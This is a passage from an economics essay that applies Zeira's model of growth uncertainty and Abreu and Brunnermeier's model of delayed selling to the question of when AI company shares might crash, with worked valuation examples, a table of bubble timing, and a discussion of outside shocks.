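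Suppose the dividend is $1 a year and grows by 20% a year, the interest rate is 10%, and investors think growth has a 2.5% chance of ending in any month, or a rate of 30% a year. Without growth the share would be worth $10 (1 ÷ 0.10). With continuous compounding, the possibility of further growth makes it worth twice as much:

price = (1 + 0.30/0.10)/(0.10 + 0.30 − 0.20) = $20

After three years the dividend has risen to $1.82 and the price to $36.40. If growth ends that day, the price halves to $18.20. The company is paying its highest dividend ever and has lost only the prospect of paying more. The share is still worth well over the $10 it would have fetched before anyone expected growth. Zeira points to the same pattern after actual crashes, including the one in 1987, and takes it as evidence that booms involve a real improvement.

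The more confident investors are that growth will continue, the further the share falls when it ends. If they put the risk of growth ending at 20% a year instead of 30%, the share costs $30 and then loses two-thirds of its value. Investors who followed Lindy's law would become more confident with each year of growth. Taken literally, the law would give an infinite price for any share whose dividend grows faster than the interest rate, because it leaves so much probability on very long booms.

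In a fuller version, companies add capital as fast as they can until the whole economy reaches a capacity that nobody knows in advance. More capital produces nothing after that point, but each new unit before it is worth more than it costs, so sensible managers keep building until they reach the limit.

In another version, the unknown is the number of new investors. Prices rise while they enter the market and fall once they have all bought. Zeira notes that the number of Americans who owned shares rose from 30 million in 1980 to 47 million in 1985, two years before the 1987 crash. After Chile liberalised its financial system, real share prices there rose tenfold between the end of 1975 and June 1980, then fell by about 60% by early 1983.

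Several of these assumptions fit AI. Nobody knows how far scaling will go, developers expand about as fast as suppliers allow, and the earlier valuation example showed how much of a developer's price depends on future growth. The model also explains why flat revenue would be enough to make investors sell, even without bad results.

Other assumptions in Zeira's model fit AI badly. Investors in the model see growth end on the day it happens, but a stall in AI could take half a year to show in public scores, and laboratories would know before shareholders did. Capital in the model never wears out, while AI servers last about six years. The model's companies pay for expansion from their profits, whereas AI companies increasingly borrow or sell new shares, so their shareholders would probably lose more than in Zeira's examples. Growth in the model stops completely at a fixed limit, but AI progress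 may slow over several years or pick up again with a new method.

His version with new investors may better describe late 2026, when AI shares fell without a stall. Banks had less room for new loans, and lenders had begun to refuse AI projects. The limit may have been how much money investors and lenders were willing to provide, which no capability test would detect.

If Zeira is right about how investors learn, the crash comes as soon as they see growth end. Forecasting the crash is then as hard as forecasting when growth will end, because investors who knew the date would already have sold.

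### Abreu and Brunnermeier: waiting for others to sell

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, consider the opposite case, in which well-informed traders know that a price is too high and keep their shares anyway. In their model, a share price rises faster than the safe interest rate. The company's prospects justify this rise only until some random date, but enthusiasts keep buying after it because they believe in a new economy. Professional traders discover one after another that the price is too high, and none knows whether they were among the first or the last to find out.

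No single trader has enough money to bring the price down. The bubble bursts when a certain share of the professional traders have sold, or when it reaches a maximum size. Each professional wants to sell just before it bursts, to make as much of the gain as possible without being caught in the crash.

A trader therefore compares the two risks. If the price is rising 2% a month faster than the interest rate and would fall 40% in a crash, she should keep the share as long as she thinks the chance of a crash in the next month is below 5% (2 ÷ 40). As the bubble grows, she would lose more in a crash, so she tolerates a smaller chance of one. She eventually sells, after knowingly holding an overpriced share for a while.

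The table applies their formula to a price that rises 30 percentage points a year faster than the interest rate. It assumes that half the professionals must sell to burst the bubble, that the professionals thought the price had a 10% chance per year of starting to rise above what the company's prospects justified, and that the bubble's maximum size is too large to affect the result.

| Time until all professionals have noticed | Half have noticed after | Each then waits | Bubble bursts after | Fall in price |
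|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 10 days | 6 months | 15% |
| 2 years | 12 months | 6 weeks | 13 months | 29% |
| 4 years | 24 months | 7 months | 31 months | 54% |

The wait grows much faster than the gap between the first and last traders to notice. Competition to get out first keeps the wait short when that gap is a year, but when it is four years, a trader who has just found out can reasonably hope that many others still haven't.

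A bubble can continue even after every trader has noticed it. Levin (2006), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of notes on the paper, explains that if all traders have noticed after one year, it takes another year until all of them know that all have noticed. Knowing that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end, would make them all sell at once, but they never reach that point.

Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed an $8.2 billion fund for George Soros, thought internet shares were overvalued and held them anyway. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses and explained, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

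News can give traders a moment to sell together, even if it contains no information about the company. If too few sell, though, the attempt strengthens the bubble for a time. Those who sold conclude that most others haven't noticed the bubble yet, and they buy back in.

The gradual spread of awareness fits AI well, since laboratory staff would know of a stall months before most customers did. If investors learned at a similar pace, over about a year, the first row suggests that prices would fall about six months after a stall. The events of August 2025 also resemble a failed attempt to burst a bubble, since AI shares fell on weak evidence but the Nasdaq reached a new record within weeks. In November 2026, heavy selling followed local votes that affected a small part of planned data-centre capacity.

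Abreu and Brunnermeier's model assumes a bubble from the start, so it can't show that AI shares are or were in one. In the model, professional investors know what a company is really worth once they notice that it is overpriced. Nobody knows that about OpenAI or Anthropic, and an investor who holds AI shares may simply believe in them. Much of the money is also in assets that can't be sold quickly: unlisted shares, bank loans, and data centres that Alphabet or Amazon build for their own use. The owners of these assets would react by cutting next year's budget, which takes longer than selling a share.

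So the delay before people act could be close to zero, as in Zeira's model, or well over two years, as in the last row of the table. The delay depends mostly on how widely investors' opinions differ, and investors have good reasons to hide those opinions.

### Shocks that come first

All of this assumes that a stall comes before disillusionment. But investors could lose confidence while models were still improving, because of higher interest rates, an accounting scandal at a large company, new limits on chip exports, a serious accident involving AI, or a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

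Suppose a stall has a 10% chance of beginning in any year, and an unrelated event that would cause lasting disillusionment has a 15% chance. The unrelated event would then come first in about 60% of cases (15 ÷ 25). Both annual chances are invented, but history suggests that the second shouldn't be small. Of the steep industry booms that Greenwood and colleagues studied, 53% ended in a crash within two years. Lindy's law gives a 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend will change at all in the same period.

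Shocks also interfere with the other estimates. If an unrelated event cuts funding, a slowdown that would have come in 2030 may come in 2028. People looking back might then blame the loss of confidence on a technical limit, when the loss of confidence had caused the slowdown. A shock can also bring forward a fall in prices that was already likely, by giving investors with private doubts an occasion to sell together, as Abreu and Brunnermeier describe. The date would depend on an election, an inflation report or a court ruling, so even a perfect understanding of AI would not help a forecaster predict it.
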